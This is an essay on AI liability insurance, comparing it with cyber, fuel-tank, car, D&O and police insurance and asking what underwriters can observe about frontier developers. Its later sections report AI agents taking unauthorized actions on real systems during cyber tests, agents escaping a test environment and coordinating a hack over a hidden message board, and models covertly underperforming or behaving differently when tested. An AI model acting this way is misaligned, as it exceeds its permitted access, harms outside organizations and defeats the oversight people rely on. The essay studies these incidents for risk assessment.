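Insurers lacked data because most companies did not have to report attacks unless personal information was involved. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. AI companies have similar reasons to keep failures quiet, and victims and insurers may never learn that AI was involved in an incident, such as when a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware.

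Few insurers had the technical skill to inspect a large company's network, and competition discouraged them from trying. An insurer that demanded a long inspection could lose the customer to a rival that only asked for a completed form. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this pressure to be at least as strong in AI insurance, where insurers compete for a new and growing market and the systems are even harder to assess.

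Lawyers made it harder to learn from incidents. Insurers often supply a lawyer to manage the response to a breach, and that lawyer may not want investigators to record which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use the record in court. The insurer then pays the claim without learning what would have prevented the breach. An AI insurer could lose the same information after an accident, or it could demand safeguards that look good to a judge but do little for safety.

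Insurers had some idea of what to require for cybersecurity, but for AI, Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and testing. They also expect insurers to cap or exclude the largest losses, as they did for cyberattacks by foreign states. They would prefer that governments require companies to report incidents and test their systems. The United States did not pass a general law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents until 2022, and Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay partly on the hope that insurers would collect the data.

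Ning's results show that they are largely right about prices, but their broader conclusion goes further than the evidence. Insurers did make some controls a condition of cover, and companies that used those controls thoroughly had fewer incidents. Nobody has shown whether insurers caused much of that improvement or almost none of it.

### The replies

In a reply, Trout argues that cyber insurers have begun to solve their information problem. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of waiting for a yearly form, and they have agreed on durable controls such as MFA and EDR. Trout thinks AI insurers could go further because they can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it behaves. He adds that cyber insurance is profitable despite its crude pricing.

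The point about scanning is good, although Ning's data suggests that prices did not yet reflect better information by 2022. Profit is weaker evidence, because an insurer can make money by charging everyone more or covering less, and both happened after 2020. Trout accepts the criticism about lawyers and says the only real remedy is for governments to require disclosure and assign liability more clearly. So both sides want reporting laws, and they disagree mainly about how much insurers could do with the data.

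A more optimistic essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, treats cyber insurance as a model to copy. It says cyber insurers lower premiums for companies with mature security and have raised security standards across the economy. It proposes that AI insurers require customers to follow an existing framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in return for full cover.

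The essay offers no data for its claim about premiums, and Ning's results contradict it. Its proposal to make good practice a condition of cover is closer to what worked. But the frameworks it recommends mostly cover how a company organizes itself, so an applicant could satisfy an insurer with documents, much as early cyber customers did with their written security policies.

### Why some controls stuck

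MFA, EDR and tested backups became normal requirements under unusually favorable conditions. Ransomware was producing frequent, expensive claims, so insurers could not wait for better data. Many insurers tightened their terms at about the same time, which made it hard for customers to find one with looser requirements. Companies could buy the controls from existing suppliers. The controls also protected customers' own businesses from being shut down, so customers already had reason to want them.

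AI insurance for deployers has some of these advantages. A business can limit what its agent is allowed to do, keep logs and require approval for large payments, and it benefits directly from fewer mistakes. But insurers have had few AI claims so far, and a company that dislikes one insurer's requirements can go to another. If AI losses rise sharply, insurers may converge on a short list of controls as quickly as they did after 2020. The list would probably be more useful if insurers tested the controls themselves and asked where a company had applied them.

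Frontier developers have far fewer of these advantages. The most serious kinds of accident have not led to a run of claims that would alarm insurers, and experts have not agreed on safeguards that would prevent them. A developer can't buy a finished product that stops a model from deceiving its testers. Many of the victims would also be people outside the company, so the developer would gain less from a precaution than a company gains from protecting its own files against ransomware.

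## Evidence from other industries on whether insurers reduce harm

Cyber insurers made some security controls a condition of cover, but nobody knows how much of the later improvement they caused. Researchers have made better comparisons in studies of a few other kinds of insurance, and legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about what the results mean.

### Private regulators or damage control

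Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers can sometimes do better than the government at making people careful, mainly because insurers have better information. A regulator has to set a standard, find out who meets it and set the penalty for violations. An insurer already does much of this when it prices policies and settles claims, and it sees the losses of thousands of customers. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they add that insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, while governments do not pay regulators for performance.

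Insurers can benefit from fewer accidents overall, even though accidents are the reason people buy insurance. According to Trout's summary of Ben-Shahar and Logue, once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it profits from every loss it prevents before renewal. Lower losses also let it cut prices and take customers from its rivals. Property insurers have graded towns' building codes and pressed for stricter ones, and car insurers lobbied the US government to make airbags mandatory.

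Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers seldom reduce harm in this way. (Schwarcz later co-wrote the critique of cyber insurance with Wolff.) Their main objection is that buying insurance makes a company less careful, and inspections and risk-based prices then make it more careful again. If the company only returns to its original level of care, society is no safer than if it had never bought insurance, and Abraham and Schwarcz don't count that as regulation.

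They also doubt that insurers have much reason to go further. If an insurer spends $50,000 helping a factory prevent fires, a competitor that spent nothing can then offer the safer factory a lower premium, and the first insurer loses its investment. Some of the benefit also goes to neighboring buildings that other companies insure.

Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers can profit from higher risk. For example, when cyber insurers pay ransoms, they help fund more attacks, which increase demand for cyber insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz dispute that insurers raise risks on purpose. They also accept that specialized insurers can be quite good at preventing losses, so the disagreement is over how often insurers do this well and what leads them to do so.

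### Trout's framework

In a December 2025 paper, Trout uses two questions to try to predict when insurance will reduce harm. The first is what makes companies too careless before they buy insurance. If a company already takes the right amount of care, an insurer can't improve on it, and moral hazard will probably make things worse. The second is whether insurers have the means and motive to correct the problem.

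Companies can take too little care for many reasons besides being unable to pay for the harm they cause. They may expect a government bailout, or spend too little on safety research because rivals can copy the results. Managers who stay in a job for a few years gain little from preventing an accident that happens once in fifty years, and people often treat a very small probability as zero.

Insurers are well placed to fix some of these problems. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbors but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street gets most of the benefit, so it has more reason than any one homeowner to pay for fire prevention.

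The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric model a company in financial trouble that is more likely to fail from weak profits than from a lawsuit. In their model, the company cuts safety spending even further than its limited assets alone would lead it to, because that spending brings bankruptcy closer. They doubt that insurance would help much. Trout replies that they consider only the premium, and that an insurer can also impose safety rules or refuse cover.

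He then sorts accidents by who gets hurt and how large the loss is.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A power tool without a safety feature injures its user | A waste facility regularly leaks a little toxic material |
| Rare, and over $100 million | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash | An oil rig causes a major spill |

Outsiders can't take their business elsewhere as customers can, so an insurer has more room to improve safety when outsiders are at risk. Trout expects insurance to help most when it covers large harms to outsiders. Companies are most likely to neglect rare disasters and least likely to be able to pay for them. An insurer also can't safely wait for claims data on a disaster that could bankrupt it, so it has to study the risk in advance. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100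 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

Whether insurers reduce harm depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and the market. A large company usually pays enough in premiums to justify an inspection, but a household usually doesn't. Long delays before claims weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, too late for the claims to affect the premiums their employers had paid.

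Trout discloses in the paper's first footnote that he works for AIUC and says the company did not fund the research. The framework doesn't especially favor AIUC, since he expects insurers to add the least when they insure agents whose mistakes hurt customers, which is most of AIUC's business. The larger problem is that he bases the framework mainly on economic theory and doesn't estimate the size of any effect.

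### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best data on whether insurers reduce harm come from gas stations. In 1988, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to cover the cost. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a gasoline tax covered most of the rest.

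By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether risk-based prices prevent leaks. The study compared records of about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

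| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have saved about $400 million at an average cleanup cost of $125,000.

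The private premiums gave owners a strong reason to install safer tanks. Zurich, a large insurer, charged a base premium of $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for the oldest single-walled ones. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in the first year by replacing them. Choosing a double-walled tank over a basic one cost up to $3,000 extra and saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, a margin that cyber insurance discounts have rarely matched.

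About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that eventually closed. A similar share of stations closed in both states, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leakier.

Michigan also started with older tanks and a higher leak rate, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was still about a quarter lower, but on this comparison the switch prevented roughly 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. Owners with private insurance also had more reason to hide leaks, because a leak raised their premiums by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, since owners who failed to report a leak faced fines of $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the soil whenever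 an owner removed a tank. They suggest repeating the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

Abraham and Schwarcz's objection also applies here, because Michigan's old fund was itself a form of insurance and did almost nothing to counter moral hazard. The comparison shows that insurance with risk-based prices prevents more leaks than insurance without them, but not whether Michigan's stations became safer than they would have been with no insurance.

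There is some reason to think they did. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* that a small owner can escape a fine for a leak by declaring bankruptcy. Yearly premiums help to solve this judgment-proof problem. Trout also cites a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that requiring insurance can improve outcomes when companies could otherwise avoid paying for the damage they cause.

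But he also counts the fuel-tank study as evidence that insurers reduce catastrophic pollution, and it is weak evidence for that because the leaks were small and frequent by his own definition. A $125,000 leak is far below his $100 million threshold, and more than six in every 100 Michigan sites leaked each year. Of the two other studies he cites on frequent, minor pollution, one found that insurance increased harm on balance, and the other found a weak reduction at best. Those results make it harder to credit insurance in general for what happened in Michigan. The steep difference in premiums between good and bad tanks probably mattered more.

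### Monitored drivers

The evidence from car insurance is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in the United States and found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers had insurance. But in a later study that Trout describes, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once they signed up.

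Unlike the cyber insurance figures, the second study separates the effect of attracting careful customers from the effect of making customers more careful. But like the fuel-tank study, it compares two kinds of insurance, so the monitored drivers might only have regained the care they had lost by being insured.

### Directors' and officers' insurance

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found much less influence in directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders. For their 2006 article, *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, they interviewed people in that market and concluded, in Trout's summary, that D&O insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate misconduct. Interviews can't measure how much misconduct there would have been without insurance, but they can reasonably show whether insurers try to prevent it.

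An insurer can look up a fuel tank's age and material, but it has no comparable way to check whether a finance chief will mislead investors next year. The executives who arrange the policy are also among the people it protects, so they may not welcome an insurer that asks awkward questions.

Insurers may also find it cheaper to prevent lawsuits than to prevent harm. In a 2015 study of insurance against discrimination claims, Shauhin Talesh found that insurers mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and did much less to promote a healthier workplace. A company could follow the insurer's advice, make fewer claims and earn a lower premium without treating its staff any better.

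### Police liability insurance

American towns buy insurance against lawsuits over their police officers' conduct. John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found that these insurers help write police departments' policies (*How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). A Travelers pamphlet, for example, explains how to conduct a strip search lawfully. Insurers also subsidize training simulators, which early research linked to fewer unjustified shootings. They inspect departments and ride along with officers, and one insurer sent representatives to police bars to listen to the gossip. Some departments have fired officers, including chiefs, at an insurer's demand.

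Insurers have power over small-town police departments because a small town can't risk operating without cover. In Sorrento, Louisiana, the police department ignored its insurer's requirements, and the insurer canceled its policy. The town council closed the department about a month later, according to Priceonomics.

Rappaport's research shows that insurers change what police departments do, but not that fewer people get hurt as a result, which he leaves to later research. LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform* argues that insurers care more about keeping losses predictable than keeping them low, and so may oppose reforms that make claims harder to forecast. Insurers might oppose sweeping changes for this reason, but they seem less likely to oppose a training course that leaves the rest of a department unchanged.

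Insurers struggle with the smallest towns, whose premiums are too low to pay for individual attention. They also do little about wrongful convictions, which can lead to enormous claims but are rare and usually come to light years later. Videotaping interrogations helps prevent false confessions, and an insurer could easily check whether a police department does it. Yet Rappaport knew of no insurer that charged departments more if they didn't videotape. He adds that insurers tend either to ignore the risk or to overreact to the latest big loss.

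The biggest cities mostly pay their own claims, so they have no insurer to satisfy. They could in principle press their police as hard as an insurer would, but departments often recover lawsuit costs through their budgets. The law professor Joanna Schwartz therefore argues that outside insurers may be better placed to apply financial pressure, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell.

### What separates the successes from the failures

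Frequent losses help insurers reduce harm because insurers can learn what works and profit from prevention within a year or two. Wrongful convictions, unlike tank leaks, were too rare for this. Precautions must also be easy to check, but this is not enough on its own. Insurers ignored videotaping, a simple and visible precaution, because the losses it prevented were rare and distant.

The customer must also have little choice about buying the insurance. Federal rules left most Michigan stations with no alternative once the state fund closed, and only large fuel companies that passed strict financial tests could insure themselves.

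A large market share matters most when the insurer itself pays for prevention. Trout cites research finding that monopoly insurers of Swiss housing invested more in reducing losses, and he notes that a single company provides some of the compulsory cover for US nuclear plants and inspects them closely. In kidnap insurance, an insurer that pays a high ransom encourages kidnappers to demand more from everyone, and scholars credit the small number of insurers with limiting this problem. Michigan's tank insurers did not need a monopoly, probably because the station owners paid for the new tanks, so an insurer that lost a customer to a rival did not lose an investment.

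Frontier AI developers don't have frequent claims, and the largest can pay their own losses, as New York does for its police. Trout argues that a large enough policy can make up for the lack of frequent claims, because an insurer that could lose billions of dollars will study the danger without waiting for an accident. Nuclear insurance supports his argument, though nuclear plants also face strict government regulation. But large potential losses may not be enough on their own. Insurers covering wrongful convictions also faced rare, expensive claims, and they still didn't reward an obvious precaution.

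## What an underwriter can observe about a frontier developer

Michigan's insurers could set the premium for a fuel tank by its age and construction, which were easy to check and helped predict leaks. What an underwriter can easily verify about a frontier developer is mostly its size, but the facts that matter most for judging the risk of a catastrophe are known mainly to the developer's own staff.

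The table starts with the evidence easiest to verify. The entries in the last column are judgments, because frontier developers have had too few large claims to test them.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Can an insurer check it? | Does it predict losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and deployment scope | Developer and its cloud suppliers | Yes, from bills and usage records | Roughly, as a measure of exposure |
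| System cards and safety frameworks | Everyone | It can read them but confirm little | Somewhat, when they admit faults |
| Third-party capability tests | Tester and developer | Yes, if a second tester gets the same access | They show what could happen, not how often |
| Security audits | Auditor and developer | Mostly | Probably, for theft and escapes |
| Incident logs | Developer | Only with access to the raw logs | Probably better than anything above |
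| Conduct inside the company | Developer's staff | Barely | Probably most important for catastrophes |

### From computing bills to conduct inside the company

A developer's bills show roughly how much computing it uses to train models, and its usage records show how widely it has deployed them. Weil would base premiums partly on both. But losses may not grow in proportion to use. GovAI found that lawsuits over frontier AI roughly tripled from their 2023 level while business spending on access to the leading models rose 25-fold. An insurer that charged in proportion to spending would have collected about eight times as much premium per lawsuit. Lawsuits lag behind the harm, though, so they may yet catch up.

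A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, test results and known faults. A safety framework sets out what the developer promises to do as its models become more dangerous. The developer writes both, but they can still contain useful warnings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses cases in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributes them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards. An underwriter who read those cards would have known about the faults, but not that one of the test environments was connected to the internet by mistake.

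System cards are also hard to compare. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. She adds that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark means that training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark.

Outside testers can produce more independent evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. An underwriter can't convert that rate into a number of claims per year, because most customers use models with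 the safeguards on. Models can also behave differently when tested or do worse work without anyone noticing, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

Security audits cover more concrete questions, such as who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Cyber insurers' experience suggests that security controls reduce claims if a company applies them thoroughly. To be thorough, an AI developer has to include its suppliers. Four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and an audit limited to Anthropic's own systems could have missed the problem.

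Incident logs are probably more informative, if someone searches them properly. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

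If an insurer had asked for a list of incidents on August 1, the developer would have answered honestly but incorrectly. The insurer also couldn't calculate an accident rate by dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts, since the model presumably had no way to reach the internet in most of them.

Conduct inside the company is the hardest to verify. Developers use models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal system called "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The report argues that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use than through customers' use. If that is right, an underwriter who looks only at released products will miss most of this risk.

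Some of this conduct becomes public. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders can sometimes inspect developers directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An insurer comparing developers would want a shared assessment like this, but the pilot covered a single month.

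### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, but relied on that document alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

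METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

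These findings could justify a low premium, but they give an insurer little reason to offer a discount for safeguards. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it may rise with the next model even if Anthropic's precautions stay the same.

An underwriter would usually see less than METR did. It might have only the public report and the developer's answers to a questionnaire, and so would overrate the monitoring. It would probably also have fewer specialists and less time.

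The doubt about detection also affects the price. Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover, and the underwriter thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a serious hidden weakness. A company with the weakness has a 5% chance of a full loss each year, and a company without it has a 0.5% chance. The expected loss is

$100 million × (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5%) = $950,000

A reviewer then looks for the weakness and doesn't find it. If the reviewer would catch a real weakness with probability d, the chance that one is still there is

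0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

If d is 80%, this chance falls to about 2% and the expected loss falls 37%, to $598,000. If d is 30%, the chance is about 7% and the expected loss falls 13%, to $825,000. So the same clean report could justify a large or small discount depending on d, and nobody has a good estimate of d for a frontier developer.

METR had much better access for its next review, on the danger that AI might automate AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An insurer might want to charge more once a developer crosses such a threshold. METR published the review on November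 5, almost four months after the date it assessed.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons for an insurer to hire its own reviewers as well. But METR published an unflattering judgment of a report even though the report's author could have blocked publication, which suggests that METR's findings deserve some weight.

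### What would have changed OpenAI's premium

After OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized shared message board. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned online explainer, reports that 1,206 agents were involved in some way and that there was evidence that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

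An underwriter would have had little warning of this from OpenAI's computing bills and customer numbers. A test showing that the models were good at hacking would have been more useful, but it would probably have raised premiums for every leading developer, because their models have similar abilities.

To charge OpenAI more than other developers, an underwriter would have needed to know whether anything inside the test environment could reach the internet and whether OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test. It would also have needed to know how many agents were running at once, whether they could communicate, and whether anyone would notice an escape within minutes or only after several days. An insurer could check most of this without understanding how the models reason. It could pay security testers to try to get out of the environment, or stage an escape and time the response.

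An underwriter in June might not have asked these questions, because insurers usually study the products a company sells, and no customer was using these models. But Anthropic's logs already contained a record of a similar failure from January, which nobody there had noticed. If Anthropic had found it sooner and told its insurer, the insurer could have asked every other developer it covered about test environments. Developers might be slower to share such an embarrassing lesson directly with their rivals.

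### How deep an audit has to go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Weil and Trout are among its many coauthors, so the paper isn't independent of the insurance proposals. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its computing hardware, and how it makes safety decisions.

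The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which matched the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and can mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, would go further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

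AAL-1 might be enough to price ordinary claims against a developer's products, because the insurer would soon see from claims data if its estimate was bad. A discount for safe conduct inside the company would need at least AAL-2, because at AAL-1 the insurer would often be rewarding the developer for how it describes itself. METR's October review looks closer to AAL-1, since METR relied on one company document, and its November review looks closer to AAL-2. Even an AAL-2 audit could miss something a developer deliberately hid, so an insurer covering the largest losses would still need to limit its exposure or charge extra for what it can't see.

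It also matters who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they inspect. Insurance offers one such model, in which the insurer hires the auditor and loses money if the audit is wrong.

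### What the loss record contains

In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND published a study of AI's insurability. They examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI from one database and 249 generative AI lawsuits from another. Hinton (2026) reports their findings in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

| Record | Largest category | Number | Share |
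|---|---|---|---|
| 713 incidents | Misinformation and deepfakes | 599 | 84% |
| 249 lawsuits | Intellectual property and improper training | 150 | 60% |

An insurer can't combine the two sets to estimate how often an incident leads to a claim, because the sets mostly record different events. People who make deepfakes rarely have as much money as a developer, and their victims may never sue. Authors and publishers do sue developers and sometimes win large sums. CSIS notes that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over its use of pirated books in training.

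An insurer that based a developer's premium on these lawsuits would mainly reward the company for licensing its training data. That may be worth rewarding, but licensing data does not help stop a model from escaping a test.

Businesses that use AI also barely appear in the loss data yet, according to Sellers (2026) in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. A company whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier will usually try to recover the money quietly, and the mistake may never be reported to a database. Incidents inside AI developers appear only if the developers notice and disclose them, and the data includes no catastrophes.

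Court records have similar gaps. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions involving AI with reported incidents and finds that the two differ in the kinds of harm and how common they are. Only about 13% of the relevant opinions concerned generative AI.

Insurers' own claims files might fill some of the gaps, but most insurers are not yet set up to track AI losses. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that the insurer Allianz found many of these losses in claims under cyber, directors' and officers' or product liability policies. Employees also use AI tools without approval or records, so even a careful claims handler may not know that AI was involved.

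### A national incident database

CSIS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to run an AI incident database modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. That system collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about hazards and near misses, and removes identifying details before sharing them. CSIS says the database is the cheapest of its four proposals and that the other three depend on it, because insurers need to know how often losses happen and how large they are.

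Incident reports could help a great deal in insuring deployers. Thousands of reports about agents making bad payments would show insurers which safeguards tend to fail. To estimate a rate, insurers would also need to know how many agents were making payments, just as an airline insurer needs to know the number of flights as well as crashes.

The database would be less useful for pricing frontier developers. There are so few of them that removing a company's name might not hide its identity, especially if the report described an unusually large training run, so developers would be wary of submitting anything damaging. Even under a legal duty to report, Anthropic could not have promptly reported its January incident, because it didn't know about it. Reports of near misses could still be valuable, particularly if they described what went wrong in enough detail for other developers to check for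 the same flaw.

### What developers hide and what an insurer can demand

Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer's training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of its security weaknesses would help thieves. The risk of lawsuits gives it another reason to keep quiet, as it did for companies with cyber insurance. People who are later harmed could use a record of bad test results to argue that the developer knew of the danger.

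A developer may also hide bad news to avoid a higher premium. The Geneva Association found some evidence of adverse selection among businesses that use generative AI, because those that had experienced a serious AI incident were more interested in insurance. An underwriter might expect the same of developers and treat a sudden request for more cover as a warning.

To limit what an audit exposes, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting some members of the audit team read sensitive files on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize material too sensitive to hand over. These arrangements would protect the developer's trade secrets better than they would protect it from lawsuits, because a court might still order it to produce the audit.

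An insurer could require in the policy that the developer keep complete logs, report any escape or unauthorized access within days, and let a named reviewer inspect its test environments. The reviewer should send findings to the insurer before the developer can edit them. Anthropic's veto over METR's October review was a reasonable condition for voluntary access, but an insurer would not want the developer to have a veto, at least over the version the insurer reads. Weil adds that an insurer can make continued coverage depend on fixing the problems it finds.

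These powers work only if the developer wants the policy. A large company that can pay most claims itself might refuse the inspection and go without cover. The insurer could cancel the policy of a developer that lied, but it may not learn about the false answer until after the loss, as happened to Travelers with ICS.

### Repricing after a new training run

Frontier models change faster than insurance policies. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

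Weil proposes something similar for premiums. The policy would last a year and cover the developer's operations as a whole, rather than a particular model. Workers' compensation insurers already adjust for change by setting a premium from the employer's estimated payroll and correcting it at the end of the year. For a frontier developer, major changes would trigger a new assessment during the year. Weil's examples are a new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights to the public, and the appearance of abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. The existing terms would continue to apply to smaller updates.

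In practice, a reassessment might go like this:

1. The developer tells the insurer before it starts a training run above an agreed size.
2. The existing policy continues for older models, while the new one gets limited cover during training.
3. Reviewers test the new model, and the controls around it, before staff can use it widely inside the company.
4. The insurer extends full cover at a new price, requires changes first, or excludes the new model.

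Suppose a developer pays 3% a year, or $3 million, for $100 million of cover. Six months into the policy, the reviewers conclude that a new model justifies a rate of 5%. The developer owes another two percentage points for the remaining half-year, which is $1 million. If the developer agrees to keep the model away from the internet until it has improved its monitoring, the insurer might raise the rate only to 4%, which would add $500,000 instead.

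Timing is the main practical difficulty. METR published its October review 97 days after the date Anthropic's risk rating applied to, and a developer may use a new model heavily in that time. The reassessment therefore has to begin well before release, and the limited cover in the second step has to be strict enough that the insurer can absorb the losses if it misjudges the risk for a few months. Releasing a model's weights requires even more caution, because the developer cannot recall them if the reviewers later find a problem.

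Developers might also try to avoid the trigger by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, or by calling months of extra training an ordinary update. The insurer could respond by adding up all the computing used for a model and its predecessors, a total it can check against bills.

A worse flaw of a trigger based on test results is that a developer can save money by not looking for dangerous abilities, if discovering one raises the premium. A trigger based on computing power avoids this problem because the assessment happens whatever the developer knows. The insurer could also order the tests itself and charge the highest plausible premium until it sees the results, so that a developer that delayed the tests would pay more.

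## Whether a premium discount is large enough to matter to a frontier developer

An insurer can inspect a developer only if the developer wants the policy. The richest developers buy little insurance compared with what they earn, so a discount would hardly affect their finances. Insurers may have more influence through cover that executives want for themselves and cover that customers insist on.

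### What frontier developers carry

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One source put the figure significantly lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face, according to a summary by Reuters' Dey. OpenAI had also discussed a captive, an insurance company that it would own and fund. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, told the newspaper that insurers lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers".

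OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed a newer figure than the $300 million that CSIS was still citing in September 2026. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so a developer relying on them would need at least six of the largest to reach $300 million.

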